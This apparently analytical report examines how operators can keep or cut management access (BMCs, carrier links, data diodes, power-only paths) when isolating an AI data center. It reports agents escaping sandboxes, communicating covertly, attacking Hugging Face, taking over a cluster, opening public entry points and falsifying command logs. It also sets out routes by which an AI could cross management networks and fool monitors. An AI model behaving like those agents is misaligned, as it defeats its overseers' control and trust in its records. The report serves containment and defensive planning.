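A program that can't use the channel between a host and its baseboard management controller (BMC) can still try to reach the management network through switches and servers that it shares with the host's network. In clusters like NVIDIA's B300 design, the two networks run on the same Ethernet fabric, and only configuration separates them. If a capable AI system is inside an isolated site and nobody is watching for attacks, operators probably shouldn't rely on that separation for more than a few hours.

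The main evidence is a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, and an incident at OpenAI. Both involved AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Neither is known to have involved an out-of-band management network, and no case of an AI agent taking one over is publicly known.

### A hardened company network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. The range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped,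 and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate "forests" of accounts and computers, for corporate, management and research use. A forest is the largest unit in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, which serves much the same purpose as a jump host. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software monitors the computers for malicious activity.

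Each model started on one computer with a connection to the network but no account in the company's directory. It had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | | |

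The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An AI system that controlled part of a cluster could use the site's own GPUs, so even the higher figures would hardly limit it. It could also make many attempts at once. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of getting through a separation, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 65%.

AISI had deliberately built a weak path into its earlier ranges, but Zero Energy had none. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in the earlier ranges. As recently as April, AISI was reporting that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, had for the first time completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Reviewing a management network's design and fixing every known weakness therefore does less to secure it than the same work would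 have done a year earlier.

### How closely the test resembles an AI site

AISI attached many caveats to the result. Some make the test look harsher than a real isolation and others make it look milder.

| Condition in the test | At an isolated AI site |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Developers also run some internal research models without full safeguards |
| No human or AI defenders responded | Staff may respond, if they still have access |
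| A setup error gave the models extra access | Errors are likely, and the AI system may already control some hosts |
| One set of Windows protections was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | The software differs, but busy clusters also have reasons to postpone updates |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | The network is far larger, but isolation cuts off outside cloud services too |
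| The models needed only one administrator's password data | Taking over the management network would be a different task |

The setup error has the most direct bearing on logical separation. A misconfigured router let the models make outside connections look like internal ones, so they could reach protected services without breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have gotten past that first layer. But the error does show how logical separation, which depends on correct configuration, can fail. Specialists had spent months securing a small network, and one device still let traffic across a boundary that was supposed to stop it. A large AI cluster has thousands of switches, any of which could have a similar mistake.

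The absence of defenders probably made the task easier, though it is hard to know by how much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside test of the same model, reported a 100% average success rate in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion there means avoiding detection, a team watching the network would have had a fair chance of noticing the attack. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI used different targets, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with this finding, and the router error may have made Zero Energy less hardened than its designers intended.

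If the defenders who monitor the cluster work in another city and isolation ends their access, the site becomes more like AISI's range, with automated protection still running but nobody responding to its alerts. This is an argument for keeping at least an outgoing feed of readings.

What the test shows about BMCs is much less clear. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as an enterprise network. Zorz mentions neither BMCs nor an out-of-band network in the range, though that list of protections is incomplete. A management forest is a set of administrators' accounts and computers, and it can run entirely over the production network. The models' target was also in the research part, so their success doesn't show that they took over the management forest.

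An AI cluster mostly runs Linux, and a switch that separates traffic with VXLAN exposes fewer services to attack than a company network full of Windows computers, so it may well be harder to break through. However, a program that took over a head node would bypass VXLAN, and even physically separate switches if the node connects to both.

The login directory may be another way in, since some owners may use the same one for BMCs and production servers. An AI system that gained control of that directory, as the models gained control of the research part of Zero Energy, could give itself BMC accounts and use them from any machine with a path to the management network.

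### Agents inside OpenAI's research network

Zero Energy was a simulation, but in July 2026 agents got past network restrictions on OpenAI's real systems. The company was measuring how well its models could attack software, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from one another, from the company's other systems and from the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator. They found that about 1,200 of these agents had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. An AI system can therefore break through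 a network boundary because something useful to its task is on the other side, even if it has no particular wish to escape.

METR's investigation did not cover the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so this account comes from OpenAI's report. On July 19, agents gained full control of a machine underneath their sandbox and moved into connected systems. They also gained administrator control of a cloud cluster and obtained login tokens for other internal services. Agents then created new public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

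The new entry points are probably the most worrying outcome for an isolated site, because the agents had changed the boundary of the network that was supposed to contain them. They could not have done this if someone had unplugged every outside cable. But if the owner had left a management uplink plugged in and relied on a firewall rule to restrict it, an AI system that controlled the firewall could remove the rule.

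OpenAI's account of what the agents reached on July 19 does not include a BMC or an out-of-band network. Part of the activity was in a rented cloud, where normally only the provider can access the BMCs. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape a software boundary and take over the tools that run a cluster, but it doesn't show whether they could have reached the hardware controllers.

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough if workloads can still reach shared services or private links that lead outside. For risky workloads, it is adding two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and another in the cluster's infrastructure, along with controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It aims to leave few or no paths out even if an entire cluster is compromised. A management network that shares switches with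 production and is separated from it by a single set of rules falls well short of that standard.

The incident also affects which records operators can trust. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the commands shown, always on a small scale. Staff at an isolated site who rely on logs from the production side could see a false record. Readings from BMCs and power equipment would give them a partly independent check.

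OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Before reconnecting an isolated site, staff would need to look for similar accounts, including on the BMCs.

### Emergency stops

An early stop would have limited the damage in July. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, which responders traced to one of the evaluations. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

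OpenAI has since described a stricter procedure:

1. Automated monitors examine agents' written reasoning and actions. When they detect something concerning, the goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
3. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

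Under the third step, responders now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. Even if notification and investigation each took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come about an hour after detection, well before the end of the fastest Zero Energy run. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is the company's own retrospective estimate.

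OpenAI is also developing tools to stop evaluations across the company by the type of workload, agent or task, and a system that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond quickly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists monitoring of agents' full records and an alignment check that a model must pass before internal use. Because the check happens before use, it can't stop a model that is already running.

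Stopping everything took much longer in July than the new rule would suggest. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations after the July 19 alert and had cut off the research workloads' outbound network access by the end of July 20. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 they found another version from that family and shut it down. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, but the late discovery suggests that staff did not have a complete list of what was running. They also still had their normal remote access, which engineers at an isolated site might not have.

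OpenAI doesn't say whether the commands for these stops travel over the production network, a management network or neither, and it doesn't mention BMCs or power controls as a backup. Other companies may have built their stops differently.

OpenAI's tool for stopping one type of agent seems most likely to run on the production side, because it needs information about which program is running where, and BMCs don't have that information. If so, a responder outside an isolated site could not send the stop command after the links were cut unless the production tools were also reachable over a surviving management link. The AI system might also have taken over those tools first, as OpenAI's agents took over a cluster's administrator controls on July 19.

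Alerts have the same problem in the other direction. When the links go down, monitors inside the site can't reach a paging service outside it. Monitors outside the site stop receiving the agents' records, and staff could take the silence to mean that nothing is happening.

The automatic stop for unanswered pages could be very useful at an isolated site because it doesn't need anyone outside to reach the machines. But both the timer and the program that carries out the stop would have to be inside the building, on equipment the AI system can't control. A timer at headquarters would still run out, but its stop command couldn't reach the site.

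## What governments and researchers advise about management access during isolation

Cybersecurity agencies already advise power companies and water utilities to put everything a facility needs on site before isolating it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the fullest version of this advice, *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*, on July 28. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists the other agencies behind it as CISA and the FBI in the United States and the national cybersecurity centers of the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

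In the agencies' example plan, remote workers lose access first, but outage investigators recommend a remote path that still works during an outage. An owner can follow both recommendations only under fairly strict conditions. Researchers who write about AI emergencies have paid little attention to this problem.

### How far advice for utilities applies

The guide covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as generators, pumps and valves. Its advice applies directly to the OT in a data center's cooling and power systems. The agencies also specifically mention data centers as places where OT shares switches and routers with other systems.

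The advice applies to AI servers only by analogy, because the threat would come from inside the isolated system. A utility isolates a trusted system to keep attackers out and the system working, whereas the owner of a runaway AI system would isolate it to protect everything else. Following the guide literally could therefore do harm. For example, the agencies want operators to manage cooling, backup power and physical security from their most critical network. If an owner took that to mean the network with the GPUs on it, the AI system might gain control of the cooling and the door locks.

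The analogy works much better if the owner treats the management network as the vital system and the production network as untrusted. The agencies' rules then help keep software on the hosts away from the power and cooling controls, but the connection between each host and its baseboard management controller (BMC) remains a weak point.

The agencies accept that an organization whose core work depends on internet-facing services may be unable to isolate each site completely, and they advise it to strengthen the boundary instead. A company that serves AI models to customers from the site could try to claim this exception, but a company that only trains models there would have little reason to.

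### Separation and isolation

The agencies distinguish physical separation from isolation. A physically separate network shares no switches, routers, signal repeaters or computers with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system and keep operating it independently. Physical isolation requires physical separation, but a separate network can still fail when someone isolates it, for example because its login server is in another city.

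To find such problems in advance, the agencies list the services that OT and other systems commonly share:

- login directories, and the services that supply names and network addresses;
- certificates and clocks;
- storage, backups and the physical servers that run virtual machines;
- the document systems that hold configurations and copies of firmware.

Most of these have already come up as possible weak points at an AI site. The document system is easier to overlook, but staff who suspect a malicious program in a BMC need a trustworthy copy of its firmware, and they can't download one during an isolation.

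The agencies recommend periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only one or a few may miss dependencies. They also tell operators to keep a secure paper copy of the plan, which is sensible because the plan is probably on a server that isolation will cut off from someone who needs it.

### What the agencies want from a management network

The agencies advise operators to physically segregate the management plane (the ports, links and workstations that administrators use to control network equipment) wherever possible. Firewalls and routers should use a dedicated management port, or a data port reserved for management if they lack one. These ports should connect to dedicated out-of-band equipment, and administrators should reach them from special workstations. This advice matters most to operators who have not yet physically separated their networks, because an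 attacker who controls a switch can undo any isolation that depends on its settings.

Many operators separate networks with virtual local area networks (VLANs), which divide one set of switches into several numbered networks. The agencies describe VLANs and similar controls as "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others. They accept these controls only as an interim step toward physical separation or strong encryption. They also don't regard software that configures a whole network automatically as equivalent to physical separation.

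The same reasoning should apply to the VXLAN separation in NVIDIA's designs. An owner could run such a cluster for a while under this advice, but would eventually need separate switches or encryption between the two networks. The agencies' caution looks well founded, because more than four months after they wrote this, AISI reported that AI models had broken through its hardened network.

Operators with widely scattered sites often have to rent lines from telecom carriers. The agencies allow this, even for management networks, on several conditions. Operators should treat the carrier as potentially hostile and encrypt the traffic with a separate device instead of relying on encryption built into the OT equipment. For rented internet-style links, the connection to the carrier should pass only packets that belong to the encrypted tunnel. The management network needs its own encryption, and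 nobody should be able to enter it remotely from a less trusted network.

This is the closest thing in the guide to official approval of the leased circuit that a remote engineer would want at an AI site. But encryption protects the line only against the carrier and anyone else along the way, not against a program at one end. If an AI system took over a head node with access to the management network, the encryption device would carry its traffic just as it carries the operators'. The owner would also need strict limits on what the site could send, enforced by equipment that the AI system could not reconfigure.

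### Cutting remote workers off first

The agencies use a fictional electricity transmission company as an example of gradual isolation. The table adds a rough equivalent for an AI site, assuming the owner's operations center has workstations on the management network and a dedicated circuit to the site.

| Step in the example plan | Rough equivalent at an AI site | Who could still control the servers |
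|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable remote workers' access through jump hosts on non-OT systems | Engineers at home lose their VPN access | Staff in company offices, at the operations center and on site |
| 2. Disable remote access from the company's own premises | Staff on the office network lose access | Staff at management workstations, in either place |
| 3. Cut all connections between OT and other systems | Cut the edge uplink and any link to the office network | The same |
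| 4. Cut lower-priority connections to other OT networks | Cut links to other sites' management networks | The same, if the operations center's circuit has high priority |
| 5. Isolate the vital systems completely | Cut every outside link, including that circuit | People in the building |

This order suits a threat from outside because it closes the ways in early, leaving an attacker fewer openings, and lets routine business continue for longer. For a runaway AI system, the edge uplink in step 3 is more urgent, because the software could probably reach the most places through it. An owner could reasonably start there and cut off home access at the same time.

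Gradual isolation is also harder to justify at an AI site. The agencies designed it for a cyber threat that worsens over time, but an AI system inside the site might notice the first cuts and rush to use the remaining links. The fastest attack in AISI's test took just over five hours, so a plan with days between steps could be much too slow. However, the agencies tell operators to define the trigger for each step in advance, and they insist on the ability to reach total isolation. An owner could choose a trigger that leads straight to step 5.

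### When a remote path can survive

After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended adding satellite links so that engineers could reach equipment when the main network failed. That advice was meant for a fault, whereas CI Fortify is meant for an intruder. Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the owner distinguishes between two kinds of remote access. Step 1 closes the route that remote workers take through jump hosts on less trusted systems. The rules for carrier links still allow a circuit that joins the management network to a guarded operations center.

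Such a circuit could therefore stay open through step 4 under these conditions:

- It starts at dedicated management workstations, and nobody can reach those from a home laptop or an office computer.
- It shares no active equipment or login service with the production network.
- Software in the cluster can't use the circuit or change the rules that restrict it.
- Staff can cut it without cutting anything else, and people in the building are ready to take over when they do.

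The requirement for separate equipment satisfies both groups, since Rogers lost its management network when the core it ran on failed. Neither group proposes the requirement about software in the cluster, which is the hardest to meet because that software can reach the management network through either head nodes or BMCs. If the owner can't close those routes, they should disconnect the management circuit at the same time as the edge uplink.

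No remote path from outside the isolated area can remain after step 5. A utility may still have remote access between its own sites, because the isolated area can include more than one building. Where a utility has its own lines between sites, the agencies recommend reserving fibers, or individual wavelengths within a fiber, for vital systems. Operators at a control center could then run a distant substation while both were cut off from everything else.

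An AI company with its own fiber could copy this by isolating the cluster and a small operations room together. A program that escaped through the management circuit would reach a room with no outside connection. The engineers would have to travel to that room, but it could be in their own city. This would still leave more equipment exposed than cutting the circuit. It would also fail if someone in the room had a computer connected to the company network.

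### Checking that the isolation is holding

The agencies want staff to verify the isolation at the start and keep checking for as long as it lasts. Staff should inspect the routing tables, which list where each router sends traffic, on both sides of the cut, because an old route could help someone break the isolation by accident or on purpose. Routers can also log each change to their tables and trigger an alert if a new route connects the two sides. Monitoring tools should regularly try to reach each side from the other and alert staff if an attempt succeeds.

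These checks could catch the timed rollback that Toonk recommends for ordinary maintenance, because the restored route would reappear in the table. They would work less well against other problems at an AI site. An AI system might control the machines that run the tests from inside and could report that a successful connection had failed, so staff should put more weight on tests from outside or from equipment that the production network can't reach. A cellular modem on a console server also might not appear in the main routers' tables.

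To avoid forgetting links, the agencies advise operators to map every connection in advance and update the map as the site changes. The map should include suppliers' remote access for emergencies, as well as cellular, satellite, radio and Wi-Fi links. Operators should also record who owns each system, what information each link carries and how soon the service must be working again after an interruption. This may be the guide's most useful advice for an AI site.

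A long isolation creates some new risks. Software misses updates, and outside specialists can see less. Staff have to carry data in and out on removable media, which can carry malicious code, and the machines that scan the media may be out of date. The agencies worry mainly about infected media coming in, but staff at an AI site would have to be at least as careful about what went out.

### US advice on BMCs and management interfaces

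Older US documents deal with management networks in ordinary use, but the NSA's 2020 advice still applies. The NSA called a physically separate management network the most secure design and a virtual one cheaper but less secure. It also warned that sharing login or logging services with the operational network creates a "hop point" between the two. An attacker who takes over a shared login server can move from the operational network to the management network, sometimes by reusing a stolen password hash without learning the password.

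On June 14, 2023, NSA (2023) announced a guide to BMCs written with CISA. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes its main recommendations. The agencies advise owners to change default passwords, put BMCs on their own VLAN, limit which machines can contact them, and restrict or block their internet access. Owners should also check for firmware updates monthly or quarterly, inspect the firmware for unexpected changes, and protect unused BMCs as if someone might connect them one day.

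Most of this advice still holds. The advice about unused BMCs is especially relevant to isolation, because a controller that nobody uses could still give software a way onto another network. The VLAN advice is now the weakest part. Putting BMCs on a VLAN is better than leaving them on the production network, but CISA has since joined the agencies that treat VLANs as a stopgap for vital systems. None of the quoted recommendations specifically covers the channel between a host and its own BMC.

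CISA issued a binding order, Directive 23-02, the day before the BMC guide came out. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Mitigating the Risk from Internet-Exposed Management Interfaces* explains that BMC interfaces such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC should never be directly accessible from the public internet. Federal civilian agencies have 14 days to take an exposed interface off the internet or put a separate access control in front of it. The order also covers serial ports that a console server exposes on the network.

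The directive sets a low standard for separation. CISA accepts VLANs, firewalls and internal addresses as ways of removing an interface from the internet, so an agency could comply while its management and production networks shared every switch. It could also keep a remote path through a VPN and a jump host. Compliance means that people on the public internet can't load a BMC's login page, but it doesn't guarantee that operators would keep access during an isolation or that software inside the data center couldn't get out.

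Directive 23-02 is probably still in force. CISA has retired ten older orders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*, but those were emergency directives, a different kind of order. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026) describes a newer binding directive on network-edge devices that no longer receive support. Directive 23-02 covers federal information systems, including those that contractors host for the government, so it doesn't bind an AI company's private cluster.

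The strictest US advice before CI Fortify came in December 2024, after hackers affiliated with China had broken into major telecom companies. CISA, the NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and others published it jointly. The agencies recommend a physically separate management network and a login server for network equipment, with no link between that server and the company's main identity store. They also recommend that staff use local accounts only in emergencies and change the password after each use. They wrote the advice for telecom networks but say it may also suit organizations with equipment on their own premises.

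An isolated AI site would benefit from both login measures and from the advice to keep copies of logs off site, which would give outside investigators a record up to the moment the site was disconnected. The agencies' advice on network settings could cause trouble. They want companies to store the settings centrally and push them to each device, and not to trust the device's own copy. If the central store is in another city, staff at the isolated site will need a trusted local copy before they can safely repair a switch.

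### Plans for AI emergencies

Researchers have begun to plan for loss of control, in which humans can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, set clear rules for escalation and hold regular exercises. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. RAND's summary of the report does not mention how operators would reach the machines during containment.

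Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, include an appendix on emergency shutdown. They consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centers, and much harder if the systems have spread to personal computers. They also see no technological hurdle to controls at the data center, such as switches that disable chips or limits on the connections between chips. They do not discuss operator access or management networks.

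This seems right about cutting power, though a straightforward task can still take days, as it did when OpenAI shut down its models in July 2026. The claim doesn't cover isolating servers that stay on to preserve evidence, which depends much more on operator access.

The most detailed of these proposals is by Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, who sorts containment measures into three classes:

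- **Class 0** covers local measures, up to disrupting a single data center.
- **Class 1** includes dividing up or shutting down networks, and turning off computing clusters or whole cloud regions.
- **Class 2** means shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, despite catastrophic side effects.

Network segmentation is a Class 1 response, but an owner isolating one site would normally be in Class 0. Gruetzemacher also proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents among AI systems, and wants a compromised breaker to leave the systems disconnected. If an owner applied that rule to a management link, engineers would lose access when the cutoff device failed. Engineers planning for outages would usually prefer the link to stay up. The rule is still safer for a site that might hold a runaway AI system, provided that people in the building can take over.

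In Gruetzemacher's framework, the emergency continues after containment because the AI system may keep running while confined and could try to deceive or persuade the people dealing with it. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, and suggests that data centers may need a special "safe mode" for restarting. This work requires access to the machines, but the sections on containment and removing the threat do not explain how anyone would get it.

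BMCs are an obvious candidate for management access during isolation, because an operator can use one to start a server from a clean disk image. They also carry the host's console, and software on the host controls what appears there. An AI system running on the host could therefore send messages to an engineer who is using the console to watch it.

### Laws and the White House Accord

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This listing does not by itself require data centers to keep a management path open or to be able to close one.

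Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control also appears in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate. It is unclear whether any of the three covers operator access. A company could assess the risk of losing control, or report an incident, without any way to reach an isolated cluster.

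The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not legally require management access during isolation. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

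*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light one-page document that refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Neither news account mentions data center isolation or management networks. An outside auditor could still ask a company to cut off a cluster and show who could control it afterward, but the company would have to agree to the test.

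## Ways of keeping operator access and what each leaves open

No law or official guide specifies how operators should reach the machines at an isolated AI site, so the owner has to choose. Five arrangements cover most of the options. Nobody has published a test of any of them at such a site, so this comparison is engineering analysis. It combines published designs and incidents with simple arithmetic, and some inputs are assumptions.

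An operator has five tasks: seeing what state the machines are in, stopping jobs, cutting power, saving evidence and restarting safely.

| Arrangement | Tasks a remote engineer keeps | What can cross the boundary | Who must be trusted | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No remote path, staff on site | None; people on site do all five | Spoken words, and files that people carry | Everyone with access to the building | Nobody on shift knows the cluster, or a password is missing |
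| 2. Separate management network with its own encrypted carrier link | All five, except hands-on work | Any data, both ways, up to the line's speed | Remote engineers and whoever maintains their workstations | The link shares a cable duct or login server with production, or a program in the cluster reaches it |
| 3. Cellular or satellite link to console servers | Text consoles and switch settings; sometimes power | Any data, both ways, usually more slowly | The same people, plus whoever runs the link's control software | No signal, or nobody remembers to cut it |
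| 4. Readings sent out through a data diode | Seeing the machines | Data outward only | People on site, who carry out the orders | Data gets lost, or someone leaves a two-way cable beside the diode |
| 5. Remote control of power only | Cutting power | An "off" command inward, perhaps a confirmation outward | Everyone who can send the command | Generators keep the servers running, or someone triggers it by mistake |

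### Staff on site and no remote path

With no remote path, a program in the cluster has no data link to use, but information can still cross the boundary through people. A technician can send information out slowly by reading a screen aloud over the telephone, or bring it in by typing what a specialist dictates. Staff can at least notice when something they are reading out looks odd.

This arrangement depends on having the right people in the building. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that organizations compete for equipment vendors and incident responders in a crisis, and advises operators to check in advance that their contracts give them priority. An owner who expects specialists to drive to the site should also know who they are and how long the drive takes.

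Crew size matters most if staff have to turn machines off by hand. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 1,389 racks if each holds 72 GPUs, the number NVIDIA kept for its Vera Rubin racks. If a technician needs two minutes to walk to a rack, switch it off and confirm that it has shut down, the whole cluster takes 2,778 minutes, or about 46 person-hours.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, cites a report from Meta of about 100 permanent jobs at a large data center. If those people worked 40-hour weeks spread evenly around the clock, about 24 would be on site at any moment, including guards and cooling technicians. All 24 could turn off the racks in just under two hours. Ten would need more than four and a half hours, which is uncomfortably close to how long the fastest attack took in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

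Cutting power to the servers at the main breakers takes minutes. The crew has to know which breakers feed the servers and whether the backup power joins the circuit before or after those breakers. If the batteries connect between an opened breaker and the servers, the servers keep running on battery power.

### A separate management network with its own carrier link

A dedicated circuit preserves the most operator access. Whether it will be there when engineers need it depends on two probabilities. Let *b* be the chance that the cut also takes down the management path. Let *q* be the chance that the path fails for some other reason, such as a dead router or an expired password, when the cut has spared it. Engineers are locked out if the cut takes the path, or if it spares the path and the path fails anyway:

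**chance of lockout = b + (1 − b)q**

The table uses a *q* of 1%. The last column adds a second circuit that has its own 1% chance of failure but shares with the first any dependency the cut might break. Both circuits then have to fail independently, so *q* falls to 0.01%.

| Chance that the cut takes down the path (*b*) | Lockout with one circuit | Lockout with two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
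| 10% | 10.9% | 10.01% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With *b* at 10%, the second circuit hardly helps, so an owner should remove shared dependencies before buying spare circuits. NVIDIA's B300 design, built as published, has a *b* of 100% because the cluster announces the routes to both of its networks over the same edge links.

There are no published values of *b* for real sites. The 10% value mostly reflects the owner's uncertainty about whether the site has a shared login server. One realistic drill can therefore move the estimate most of the way to 0 or 100%, whereas measuring *q* takes years of records.

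The management and production networks may share software, which is less obvious than sharing a cable. Cisco encourages companies to consider reusing retired production equipment in the management network, provided it still has a support contract. This saves money, but if both networks run the same maker's software, a faulty update or an attack that affects one could also affect the other.

Encrypting the line hides its traffic from any monitoring the company does further along the route, so the owner has to inspect and limit that traffic inside the building, before it enters the encryption device.

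*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on the theft of AI models, recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message that leaves a server must match a request from outside. On a management link, baseboard management controllers (BMCs) could reply to engineers' requests but send nothing unprompted. This would block automatic alerts, so engineers would have to request readings at regular intervals. The policy doesn't limit what a reply contains, and it fails if an attacker controls the workstation that sends the requests.

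### A cellular or satellite link to console servers

A wireless link avoids the cable ducts that the production links use, which should lower *b*, though not necessarily to zero. A cell tower's connection to the rest of the carrier's network may run through the same duct or exchange as the site's fiber. A satellite link avoids this problem but needs a clear view of the sky and a cable from the roof.

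An engineer can use a console server to change switch settings, which could be enough to shut down ports and separate groups of servers. The engineer can't turn servers off this way unless the console server also reaches BMCs or the racks' power strips.

A console server is often connected to the rest of the management network. Cisco recommends connecting each one to both the management routers and the management switches, so that one failure doesn't disable it. If the console server also has a cellular modem, it connects the cellular network to the whole management network. An owner who wants the cellular link to reach only text consoles would have to omit those connections and accept a less reliable console server.

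Cisco's design for critical sites exchanges selected routes among the management network, the staff VPN and the wireless links. Because the control software runs in a public cloud, the owner also has to trust the cloud provider and everyone who can log in there. The design suits an outage, but at an isolated site it lets a program reach more networks.

### Readings out, orders by telephone

An attacker who controls a firewall can rewrite its rules, but no software can make a data diode carry data backward. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe a diode they built from two converters that turn network signals into light, joined by an optical splitter. The splitter sends light to the receiving converter and back to the sending one, which won't transmit unless it detects a connection. They covered the receiver's transmitting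 port with electrical tape. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

Ordinary network connections begin with a handshake, in which each side replies to the other, but a diode blocks the replies. The Australian Signals Directorate cites dropped handshakes as one way a badly deployed diode can harm operations, and tells operators to get expert advice. At an AI site, a collecting computer inside the boundary would exchange data with the BMCs and power equipment, then send the results out through the diode.

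Over a one-way link, the receiver can't ask for lost data again. In experiments by Story and den Besten, 99.99% of packet losses occurred because the receiving program processed packets too slowly. Netcat, a simple existing tool, completed only 93.89% of its transfers. Two other programs worked reliably once the researchers had found suitable settings, as did the researchers' own program, which sends redundant data and detects errors. An occasional loss hardly matters for temperature readings sent every minute, but staff should send several copies of any log that investigators need complete.

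Plants usually install an outward-pointing data diode to send readings out while keeping intruders from getting in. When the threat is an AI system inside, the diode leaves open the outbound direction, which worries the owner most, and doesn't limit how much data can leave. It still prevents anyone outside from logging in, and a program that sends data out gets no reply through the diode.

The choice of readings has to limit how much data can leave. If each of the 1,389 racks reported 100 bytes a minute, the stream would average about 18,500 bits per second, or 200 megabytes a day. A program that replaced every reading with stolen data would need nearly 14 years to send a terabyte. If the collector instead reported 100 bytes a minute from each of the roughly 98,600 management ports in a cluster of GB300 racks, sending a terabyte would take about 70 days. Rack-level readings are probably enough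 to confirm that machines are on or off, and the owner can take them from power equipment that the hosts don't control.

The remote engineer telephones instructions to the people on site, so this arrangement needs a competent crew as much as the first one does. It also depends on nobody adding a cable that bypasses the diode. In their laboratory, Story and den Besten connected the two computers directly by Ethernet so that one could control the other, and connected both to the campus network for remote management. That was sensible for an experiment, but at an isolated site either connection would make the diode pointless.

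### Remote control of power only

A power-only path would let someone outside stop the machines without being able to log in to them. Texas already has something similar for grid emergencies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to set up a way, including any equipment needed, to cut the load of large customers connected after December 31, 2025 during such an emergency. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls the power to disconnect data centers remotely a "so-called 'kill switch'".

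Cutting a data center's grid supply would be a poor way to stop an AI system, because backup generators can keep the servers running. As an emergency deepens, another part of the law lets the grid operator have large customers with enough backup generation either reduce their load or run on their own generators. Both options help the grid equally, but running on generators does not help contain an AI system.

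An accident in Virginia showed the same thing on a large scale. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid without warning after a power line failed, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. A first group, drawing 2,970 megawatts, disconnected when the line failed, which raised the grid's voltage so much that a second group followed. The data centers switched to backup generation, so their computers presumably kept running.

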